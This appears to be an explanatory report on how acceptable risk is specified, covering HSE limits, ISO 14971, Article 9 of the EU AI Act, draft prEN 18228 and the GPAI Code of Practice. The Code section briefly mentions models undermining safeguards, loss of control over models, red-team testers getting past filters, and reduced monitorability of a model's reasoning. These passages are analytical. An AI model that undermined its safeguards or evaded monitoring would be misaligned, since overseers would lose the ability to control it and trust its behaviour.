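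In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected an argument based on the total cost of precautions in all mines, because some mine roads were more dangerous than others. An owner had to weigh the risk on a particular road against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk, and whoever creates the risk bears the burden of proof.

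The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later added outer limits. It developed them for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended them to other industries in 2001. They refer to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Annual risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Intolerable except in unusual circumstances |
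| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable except in unusual circumstances |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Someone who worked for 40 years at the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE chose that figure because it was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced. As with Concorde, the limit was based on a risk that people were already running. The public gets a stricter limit because others impose the risk on them, often without paying them for it.

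Suppose 50 factory workers each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death from a press, which puts the risk in the middle band. A new guard would halve that risk for 20 years, so on average it would prevent 50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £100,000. The factory must buy the guard if it costs £60,000, but need not if it costs £5 million. At £200,000 it should probably still buy the guard, since a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed multiplier, but it expects companies to spend proportionately more as the risk approaches the upper limit.

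Most companies never do this calculation. HSE normally asks first whether they follow their industry's recognised good practice, and for common hazards the answer usually decides whether they pass the test. The test is therefore easiest to apply where an industry already agrees on which precautions work.

The limits for individuals also do little to address disasters, because a plant could keep every neighbour's risk very low and still be capable of killing hundreds of people at once. In 2001, HSE added a separate guideline that treats an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

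### Criteria written by the manufacturer

ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels, because one level could hardly suit both a tongue depressor and a heart valve. UL 4600 gives makers of self-driving vehicles similar freedom.

Senior managers must first write a policy for setting the criteria. The policy must ensure that the criteria are based on applicable regulations and relevant standards, and that they take account of the state of the art and the known concerns of people such as patients and doctors. The company then sets the criteria themselves in a risk management plan for each device. For an insulin pump, the plan might accept a minor skin reaction in one patient in 100 but a dangerous overdose in fewer than one in a million.

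Engineers identify the hazards, estimate each risk and compare it with the criteria. If a risk is too high, they have to reduce it, with warnings as the last resort, as in Guide 51. If they cannot practicably reduce it further, the company may still accept the risk by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it. The company also has to judge the overall residual risk of the device, because many small risks can add up to a large one. It has to keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

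The plan must also contain criteria for cases where nobody can estimate the probability of harm, as often happens with software. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that software capable of causing a hazard would fail. The severity of the possible injury alone then determined how carefully they had to develop the software.

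A lenient company can use this freedom to write lenient criteria. An auditor can confirm that the criteria exist and that the engineers applied them, but will find it harder to object that one overdose in a million is too many. In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation limits this freedom by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They cannot stop merely because a risk meets their own criteria. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, borrows from ISO 14971.

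### What AI developers lack

The methods differ in how much a company has to know before it can use them:

| What the company needs | Numerical target | Reasonably practicable test | Manufacturer's own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Essential | A rough estimate, or agreed good practice | Needed for criteria that use probabilities; others can rest on severity |
| Known exposure | Essential | Needed to value a precaution | Needed, through a defined intended use |
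| Independent components | Essential wherever engineers multiply probabilities | Needed only if the estimate relies on them | Needed only if the estimate relies on them |
| A stable design | Essential, or the calculation expires | Helpful; the company repeats the comparison after a change | Helpful; the company reviews the risks after a change |

AI developers have plenty of test results, but these are rarely failure data in the sense that aviation uses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test prompts or tasks, and found that 79% relied solely or mainly on pass/fail rates. These rates measure how often a model fails on test prompts, which is different from the probability that it will harm someone in use. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14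 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. An engineer could not build aviation's scale from results like these, because its limits depend on severity. Testing alone is also a very slow way to show that failures are rare.

The same review shows how much exposure matters. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 language model from the company Anthropic, with how often each kind of request appears in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 98% of test requests involving self-harm and 85% of those involving sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries, and sexual ones about 6%. By the paper's formula, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request in about 1 in 90,000 queries and a sexual one in about 1 in 110. (The paper prints about 1 in 830 for the latter, which does not follow from its inputs.) Most of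 the gap comes from how often users make each kind of request, which benchmark scores don't measure.

The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what people will use it for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of these models depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the products that other companies build on them. It also finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The FAA had a similar problem with evacuation equipment, where it could not define the scenarios and gave up on setting a probability.

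The British limits, too, allow more deaths as more people are exposed. HSE calls an annual risk of one in a million broadly acceptable, which for the 5,000 neighbours of a factory means one death in 200 years. If a chatbot with 100 million users exposed each of them to the same risk, it would cause about 100 deaths a year, which few regulators would accept.

Independence is also difficult to establish. Suppose a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in 100, and a second model that checks its answers misses one in 100 of those wrong answers. If the errors are independent, both models fail on 1 dangerous request in 10,000. But if the two models were trained on similar data, a request worded to get past one may well get past the other, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Under the FAA's rule, a manufacturer who could not rule this out would have to count both mistakes as one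 failure.

Aircraft designs are stable enough for evidence to accumulate. A manufacturer has to assess modifications to a certified aircraft, and can sometimes rely on an older system's service record if it shows that the new system is closely similar. An AI company may replace a model within months, and the new model can behave differently in ways nobody designed, so the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

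Another difficulty is that the older numbers were never meant to cover deliberate attacks. The JAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it considers, and IEC states that IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who might damage a safety system. A relay's failure rate does not depend on anyone's intentions, but a person trying to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot will rephrase the request until something works. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 random attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can automate a million attempts.

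### Where the comparison still holds

These objections apply mainly to general-purpose models. The maker of an AI fall detector can freeze the model, define the rooms where it will work and estimate how often elderly people fall. The maker can then measure how many falls the device misses and compare the result with the kind of criteria ISO 14971 requires. For automated trucks, the accident rate of human drivers provides a historical baseline, so the proposed BUILD America 250 Act can use the third step of the Concorde derivation.

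A numerical target can also apply to the equipment around an AI system. If an AI program controls the temperature of the chemical vessel, a conventional shutdown system with its own sensor and power supply can still meet SIL 2 or SIL 3. The engineer needs a cautious estimate of how often the AI program will let the vessel overheat, but does not need to understand why. This works only when the harm passes through a physical point that a simple device can guard, so it does not work for an AI system that gives bad medical advice.

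Aviation's treatment of software is a closer precedent for general-purpose models than its one-in-a-billion figure. Because authorities could not count the errors remaining in software, they required more rigorous development where failure would have worse consequences. This approach does not transfer completely to general-purpose models. The FAA expects developers to identify all of a system's requirements, confirm that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, but nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a model that answers questions on any subject.

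The British test needs less information, but it is hard to apply when experts dispute the size of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the amount worth spending to prevent it differs by a factor of 1,000, and the "gross disproportion" test doesn't establish which estimate to use. The burden of proof from *Edwards* is easier to apply to AI. A developer that leaves out a known precaution can still be required to show what the precaution would have cost and how much risk it would have removed.

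## How does Europe's draft risk management standard handle "acceptable" risk?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment or what level of risk is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, that is supposed to turn this requirement into a procedure.

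### What Article 9 requires

The Future of Life Institute reproduces the article on its website about the Act. A provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from using the system as intended. It estimates and evaluates those risks and the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also evaluates risks that come to light after release, and adopts measures against the risks it has identified.

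The provider must remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where a risk cannot be eliminated, the provider adds controls if appropriate. It also gives information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. For example, a company that sells triage software to hospitals has to consider that a tired nurse may stop questioning the software, because better screen design and instructions can make that less likely. The company doesn't have to fix a shortage of doctors.

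The provider also has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, which requires numbers that the Act does not specify.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, traced this phrase to EU law on medical devices. That law ties the duty to the balance of benefit and risk, but the proposal did not. Read literally, the proposal set no point at which providers could stop reducing risk, because they could always add another safeguard.

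Medical device makers had already worked under a literal reading. In 2010 the Commission objected to the European edition of ISO 14971 because it allowed manufacturers to weigh costs when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Manufacturers then had to reduce every risk regardless of cost. The industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that such a strict rule encourages companies to hide how they really decide.

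They preferred the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which would have required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced as far as technically feasible, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final Act keeps "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" before "judged", and Article 9 does not mention experts or stakeholders.

### Whether a provider may count the cost

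Fraser and Bello y Villarino take their idea of reasonableness from the law of negligence, in which courts consider four factors:

- how likely the harm is;
- how severe it would be;
- what a precaution would cost;
- how far the precaution would make the activity less useful.

Speed limits illustrate the last factor. A limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent nearly all road deaths but make cars almost useless. The same reasoning also means that a provider should not sell a system that remains very dangerous relative to its benefits even with every feasible safeguard.

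Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest using the British "gross disproportion" test from *Edwards* to keep companies from giving cost and safety equal weight. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article on the final text, Teichmann reads Article 9 this way. On that reading, the provider must also be able to explain why any remaining risk is minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh it.

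The Act's wording only partly supports Teichmann's reading that cost counts. Article 9 asks for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in applying the Act's requirements together, which suggests some weighing. But "technically feasible" describes what engineers can do regardless of cost, and the legislators left out the word "reasonably" although it was available to them. Lawyers still disagree on whether cost counts. Teichmann's reading is easier to apply and requires a company to write down its reasons, but a company that relies on it takes a legal risk until the EU Court of Justice decides the question.

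### Acceptable to whom?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) raise a different objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, that the proposed Act left developers and other experts to make most of the decisions about which risks are acceptable. An engineer can estimate how many people a system will harm, but deciding whether that number is acceptable requires a value judgement. The proposed Act defined roles for providers, users and assessors, but none for the people the system makes decisions about.

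Experts and the public can disagree even about which error is worse. Laux and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues on algorithms that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Participants minded more when the algorithm cleared someone who went on to offend than when it flagged someone who did not. Many criminal justice systems have the opposite priority. None of the experiments and surveys in the review had participants from the EU, so this is only weak evidence of what Europeans would say.

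The Commission once called judging an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who quote this statement, accept that the judgement is political and want regulators to guide it and affected groups to contribute to it. Laux and colleagues also favour participation, but they doubt that any single decision before sale can establish that a system deserves trust. They want continuing checks by assessors independent of the developer.

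Both proposals are hard to put into practice because somebody has to decide whether each system's risk is acceptable before it goes on sale, and a parliament can't examine thousands of systems. The final Act leaves the first decision to the provider, which knows the system best but also gains the most from a lenient answer.

### The draft, clause by clause

National standards bodies sell the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228. A free sample of the Slovenian edition includes the contents list, introduction, scope and some of the definitions, but the requirements are only in the paid edition. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) covers some of what the sample omits, though it describes the risk management process as it stood in February, before the enquiry edition. VDE is a German electrotechnical association that sells consulting on the subject.

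According to its scope, the draft requires providers to set "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and is not intended for managing risks to the organisation. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts when it can affect people.

The draft begins with management, in clause 4. One subclause, under management responsibilities, covers the policy for establishing risk acceptability criteria. Separate subclauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. This arrangement closely follows ISO 14971 and means that a provider decides what risk it will tolerate before it analyses the system. The provider also keeps a risk management plan and a risk management file, which contains the records the process produces.

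In the risk analysis (clause 6), the provider starts from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to a note to the definition, misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so it can include both deliberately tricking the system and relying on it too much. The provider then identifies the system characteristics that affect risk, followed by hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, and finally estimates each risk.

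**Evaluation and testing (clauses 7 and 8).** The provider compares its risk estimates with the criteria for acceptable risk. According to VDE, the provider must reduce unacceptable risks before the product reaches the market. Testing has its own clause, with subclauses on the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. VDE says the purpose of testing is to find critical risks early and verify that the system stays within defined limits.

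**Risk control (clause 9).** VDE lists the same order of safeguards as Guide 51, with information and training for users last. Its claim that Article 9 sets no priority among measures seems too strong, because the article applies controls to risks that design cannot eliminate. After adding the safeguards, the provider verifies them, evaluates the residual risks again and checks that it has dealt with all of them.

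**Overall evaluation and review (clauses 10 and 11).** The provider next judges all the residual risks together. If they are unacceptable overall, the provider may not sell the system, according to VDE. If they are acceptable, the provider describes them in the instructions for use. It also reviews the whole process before release.

Clause 12 covers monitoring after release, when the provider collects information, reviews it and acts where necessary. VDE expects the system's own logs to be a main source. The draft relies here on prEN 18229-1, an unfinished standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. That standard is the draft's only normative reference, meaning a document whose content forms part of the requirements.

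ISO 14971, the medical device standard, has a separate clause on weighing a device's benefits against its residual risk, but the contents list of prEN 18228 has no such heading. The draft may cover benefits under another heading, but a company used to ISO 14971 should not assume that a large benefit will justify accepting a risk that fails its criterion.

### A triage tool, from hazard to overall judgement

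Suppose a company develops software that marks patients arriving at an emergency department as urgent or able to wait. A nurse can overrule it. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The figures that follow are invented.

The hazard is that the software rates an urgent patient as able to wait. For example, someone with sepsis might sit in the waiting room for three hours and die. The department sees 100,000 patients a year, of whom 2,000 need immediate treatment. If one of these patients waits too long, the chance of death or permanent injury is 1 in 10.

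The company bases its criterion on existing practice. Nurses working without the software miss 3% of urgent patients, which leads to six serious harms a year, so the company decides in advance that the software may cause no more than six in this way. It then tests the first version:

| Per year | Nurses alone | First version | After redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
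| Rated as able to wait | 60 (3%) | 160 (8%) | 80 (4%) |
| Corrected by a nurse | – | 80 | 40 |
| Wait too long | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Serious harms | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The first version fails because its residual risk is eight serious harms a year and the limit is six. Design changes take priority over warnings in the manual, even though a warning would be the cheapest response. The company therefore changes the software to mark a patient as urgent whenever its assessment is uncertain. This halves the missed cases and reduces the residual risk to four serious harms a year.

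The size of the test matters as much as the result. If the redesigned software misses 40 of 1,000 urgent test cases, its true miss rate is probably between about 3% and 5.4%. Even the upper figure would mean fewer than six serious harms. If it misses 4 of 100 cases, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%, and the company could not be confident that the new version is better than the old one.

The redesign also sends more patients who don't need priority to the front of the queue, which delays others. The company estimates that these false alarms will cause two serious harms a year, the same as under existing practice, and that outages will cause one every two years. It sets the limit for overall risk below the eight harms under existing practice, because it thinks patients should benefit from the change.

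| Serious harms per year | Limit | Estimate | If nurses correct only a quarter of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent patients | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outages | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall | 7 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The software passes if nurses correct half of its errors, as the company assumes. Teichmann cites a busy doctor who relies too heavily on an AI system's suggestions as an example of foreseeable misuse. If nurses do the same and correct only a quarter of the errors, every individual risk still meets its limit, but the overall risk does not. The company therefore has to observe nurses using the software under realistic conditions before it can defend its judgement, and keep checking after release.

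Even after a pass, the company may have to do more. Suppose adding a second model could prevent one more serious harm a year. This is technically feasible, so a literal reading of Article 9 would require the company to add it whatever the cost. Under Teichmann's reading, the company would have to add it if it cost €500,000 a year but could probably leave it out if it cost €20 million.

### When the errors fall on one group

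Now suppose that 400 of the 2,000 urgent patients belong to an ethnic minority. The redesigned software misses 3% of urgent patients from the majority and 8% of those from the minority, so its overall miss rate is still 4%. Nurses working alone missed 3% of both groups.

| Serious harms per year | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Redesigned software | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |

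The software prevents two serious harms a year overall, but minority patients are worse off than before. A criterion based only on the total would not reveal this. The difference also bears on the right to non-discrimination under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The company first has to decide which patients to count as harmed. Only 1.6 minority patients a year suffer serious physical harm, but the software underrates 32, and all 400 face the higher error rate. If discrimination is itself the harm, a patient whom the software treats worse because of ethnicity may have been harmed even if a nurse corrects the rating. Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that threats to human rights are difficult to quantify, unlike measurable threats of physical harm.

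Next, it needs a criterion. It could require that no group be worse off than under existing practice, which would mean cutting the minority's miss rate to 6%. It could instead require equal miss rates, which would mean 3% for both groups. But equality alone is a poor criterion, because the company could also achieve it by making the software miss 8% of cases in both groups, which would return total serious harms from missed cases to eight a year.

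Annex C of the draft, which covers fundamental rights, has a section on establishing acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". The draft can call an interference acceptable because, in human rights law, an interference with a right can be lawful if it is justified, necessary and proportionate, while a violation cannot. Courts normally decide whether an interference is justified, usually after it has happened, but here the company would have to judge this before selling the software. Annex C is marked "informative", so it offers guidance without adding requirements.

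The guidance has few established methods to draw on for risks to fundamental rights. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a European standards forum, Prinzie writes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety but that methods for rights are lacking. If an AI system wrongly rejects a student from a course, for example, its benefits to others typically cannot compensate for infringing that student's right to education. Prinzie asked readers to suggest methods. The only reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and pointed to a document on AI in network management. The exchange shows that one practitioner looked for a method and did not find one, but it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

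Some rights may not be open to balancing. Laux and colleagues cite 2019 guidelines from the Commission's expert group on AI, which treat human dignity as absolute. Non-discrimination is more complicated, because EU law can permit a neutral practice that disadvantages a group if it is sufficiently justified. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limit for bias but thinks systematic discrimination would probably be an unacceptable residual risk. A miss rate more than twice as high for one ethnic group is at least a strong candidate for such a risk, and the company would be unwise to defend it by pointing to the lower total.

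Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the acceptance of residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The triage example supports that description. Adding up injuries works reasonably well when any patient might be the one harmed, but badly when the same people bear the extra risk every time.

The company can find the gap only if it knows which test patients belong to the minority, but data on ethnicity has special legal protection. The 2026 amendments to the Act, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, allow providers to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects patients' privacy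 but could make it harder to check a year later whether the gap has returned.

If the hospital is a public body, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses the software. ETUC describes a guide to these assessments, from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a partner organisation, that recommends involving people the system may affect. Minority patients might therefore have a say at the hospital, but only after the company has set its criteria and finished the design.

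### Does the provider set its own pass mark?

The triage company set the limit of six harms itself, estimated the harms and declared that it had passed. Laux and colleagues report the criticism that the Act leaves the acceptability decision to companies with an economic interest in selling the system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect commercial providers to resolve uncertainties in favour of lower costs. According to its scope, the draft standard will not set a level of acceptable risk that would prevent this.

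Defenders of the approach can answer that the draft constrains how a provider sets its criteria. The criteria have to be objective, management needs a policy for setting them, and an annex covers "objective evidence" for them. The provider's reasoning belongs in a file that an authority can demand to see. Because the Act requires test thresholds in advance, there should be a record if a company raises its limit after a disappointing test. The draft provides for updating the criteria, so an inspector would need to check when and why they changed.

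This answer works well against dishonesty but less well against leniency. The triage company used its own department's nurses as the baseline. If it had chosen an excellent department, where nurses miss 1.5% of urgent patients and three patients suffer serious harm, the redesigned software would have failed, with four seriously harmed. If it had chosen an overstretched department, where nurses miss 5% and ten patients suffer serious harm, even the first version of the software would have passed, with eight seriously harmed.

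All three baselines could rest on excellent data. The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can prove that nurses in a particular department miss 3% of urgent patients, but not that 3% is tolerable or that this department is the right comparison. Annex D, which covers evidence, is unlikely to settle such choices because it is only one page long and is informative (non-binding).

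For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside body has to read the file before sale. Triage software that also counts as a medical device will often need assessment by a notified body, but Laux and colleagues warn that such assessors depend on fees from the companies they assess and may want repeat business. Patients have no general right to see the file. Article 9 of the 2021 proposal would have required providers to tell users about residual risks. The final article dropped that requirement, although the Act's rules on instructions still require warnings about foreseeable circumstances that may create risks.

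Part of the objection therefore still holds. A provider that follows the procedure will have to commit to a limit and record reasons that others can challenge, which is better than an unexplained claim that a product is safe. But an authority that wants to reject the limit will need its own view of what risk is acceptable, and the draft does not provide one. If the Commission cites the standard, the presumption of conformity will also require the authority to prove that the provider chose badly. A standard for emergency departments could narrow the choice by naming the baseline, such as the average performance of nurses across a country.

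### The 2026 enquiry

The working group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC. The enquiry edition followed in May 2026. DIN published it in German and English in September, and the enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November.

CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. They can skip the formal vote if the draft succeeded, but if it failed they will have to revise it and hold that vote, as they did for EN 18286. That standard took about eight and a half months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in late July 2027, about four months before Article 9 starts to apply to the triage company.

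## How is acceptable risk specified for the most capable general-purpose models?

Triage software has one job, so its maker can count urgent patients and missed cases, but a model that writes code, explains chemistry and operates other programs has no fixed set of uses to measure this way. The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable of these models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate risks that could spread at large scale, but unlike Article 9 it does not mention acceptable risk. The test for acceptable risk comes from the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

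### Why a code came before a standard

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard covered them, and the Commission had not requested one. Existing AI standards were a poor substitute because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most of those on risk management were written for narrow systems. A new standard would also have come too late, since EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to get from the Commission's first request to the Official Journal.

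The Code's safety and security chapter took about nine months to draft. The European Commission appointed independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting, according to the chairs' statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied.

Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The European Commission (2025) says they can use this chapter for that purpose. But under the Code's opening objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory can do everything in it and still face questions about whether it complies. Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance, though commentators sometimes describe the Code's effect that way.

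A provider that does not sign the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, so officials may still compare a non-signatory's methods with the Code.

### From a risk estimate to a release decision

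Each signatory writes a framework describing how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, develops scenarios in which they could cause harm, and tests the model. Measure 3.4 then requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

A company may express its risk estimate in words or numbers. The Code allows scores such as "moderate" or "critical", and a company may also combine verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high". A more ambitious company could give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. A numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion per flight hour can't be applied to a rating of "moderate", so the form of the estimate determines how exact the rest of the argument can be.

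Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers. A tier is a level of capability that corresponds to a certain level of risk, such as being able to carry out an attack that currently needs a skilled team. The company may add other ingredients, including the model's tendencies and the risk estimates themselves, but capabilities are compulsory and the tier has to be measurable. For risks outside the Code's own list, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It has no such choice for the four listed risks:

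- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities. Otherwise, a company could end its scale at its newest model and have no plan for the next one. The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and include an estimate of when the company will reach a higher tier.

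When a risk reaches a tier, the company needs stronger safeguards, but the risk can still be acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the company to justify why its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. In this justification, the company has to explain what "acceptable" means. The Code provides no level of harm against which to compare the risk.

The company then adds a safety margin, which must be "appropriate" but has no set minimum. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when someone connects it to better tools. The tests may have underestimated the model's capabilities. The safeguards may also fail, because users get around them or the model undermines them.

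Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The rule therefore applies even to a model that only the company's own staff use. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It can also withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary.

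The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework and a report on each model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must include the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. This is useful because it commits the company to a prediction that can be proved wrong. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

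### A cyber example

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template, from the perspective of an imaginary developer. The November 2025 version has two tiers for cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself.

| Subject | What the Code requires | What METR's template fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | A measurable level of capability | Solving, with 50% reliability, attack exercises that take a median human expert eight hours |
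| Tier not yet reached | At least one | The same test with 40-hour exercises |
| Safeguards | A high-level description for each tier | Identity checks, monitoring and filters at the first tier; highly vetted users and usage limits at the second |
| Lighter tests during development | Trigger points that the company chooses and justifies | Several, including each doubling of effective computing power |
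| Safety margin | "Appropriate" to the risk | The factors listed in the Code, with no figure |
| Overall risk | Some method for judging it | Left open, with examples |

METR warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may be insufficient for them. It also says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied the template would therefore still have to write the justification, which is the most important part.

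Suppose a company adopts the eight-hour tier and gives its new model 100 exercises of that length. (These figures are invented.) The model solves 41, fails 54 and refuses to attempt 5. The refusals are ambiguous because the model might have been able to solve those exercises. The company also knows that outside users have gotten better results from its earlier models than its own testers did, so it adds a margin to the score.

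| | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 41% | 46% |
| With a margin of 3 percentage points | 44% | 49% |
| With a margin of 6 percentage points | 47% | 52% |

The tier begins at 50%, so the model reaches it only if the company counts refusals as successes and chooses the larger margin. Counting refusals as failures would be hard to defend, since testers following the Code should bring out everything a model can do. The choice between three and six points is much more open. Both margins are small, given that chance alone could move a score based on 100 exercises by about ten points in either direction.

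When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, for dangerous capabilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. The Code did not prescribe this choice, which is cautious because it risks overestimating the model rather than missing a capability. OpenAI disclosed the choice, but Martino Lena objects that nothing in the company's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

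Suppose the imaginary company is cautious as well and treats its model as having reached the first tier. Under the template, customers who want advanced cyber functions must prove their identity, and the company sends everyone else's requests for such functions to a weaker model. It also monitors use, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters. The Code requires such safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, so the company hires testers, who get past the filters in two days.

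At this point the company can't rely on the filters to keep the risk acceptable. It could postpone the release while it improves them, or offer the cyber functions only to security firms that it has vetted. It would have to repeat the assessment before that narrower release. Its report to the AI Office might state that the justification would fail if a vetted customer leaked access, or if new tools raised the model's score above a stated level. The template would also have the company repeat the full assessment at least every six months while the model remains its most capable on the market, with some exceptions.

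GPT-6 Astra also shows how much judgement goes into assessing safeguards. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning, the text it produces while solving a problem, had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway and treated alignment, the model's trained disposition to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. It also said that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The Code requires signatories to include this kind of weakness in their safety margins but does not determine how large a weakness should stop a release, so OpenAI set that limit itself.

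### Company frameworks and international standards

Some companies were writing safety frameworks before the Code existed, largely without using the standards that other industries rely on. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), an Oxford-led study, compared these frameworks with those standards. It found that the frameworks had several practical features suited to advanced AI: capability thresholds, lists of severe risks and events that trigger new tests. Some also had channels for reporting incidents and arrangements for outside assessment.

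The frameworks often left out the reasoning that connects these parts. They did not explain how the company defined risk, why it set a threshold at one level rather than another, or what a test result, such as passing a biology test, implied about the probability and severity of harm.

International risk management standards are strong on these points. They have a settled vocabulary, and they require companies to justify their criteria, look for risks systematically and check whether the whole process works. But they are often abstract and were not written with advanced general-purpose models in mind, and committees revise them slowly. A company that followed ISO 31000 carefully would still have to decide which cyber test to run on its model.

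Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend combining the two. The Code follows a similar plan, which is unsurprising because Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. The Code takes capability tiers from company practice and, like a risk management standard, adds estimates of probability and severity and a duty to justify the criteria.

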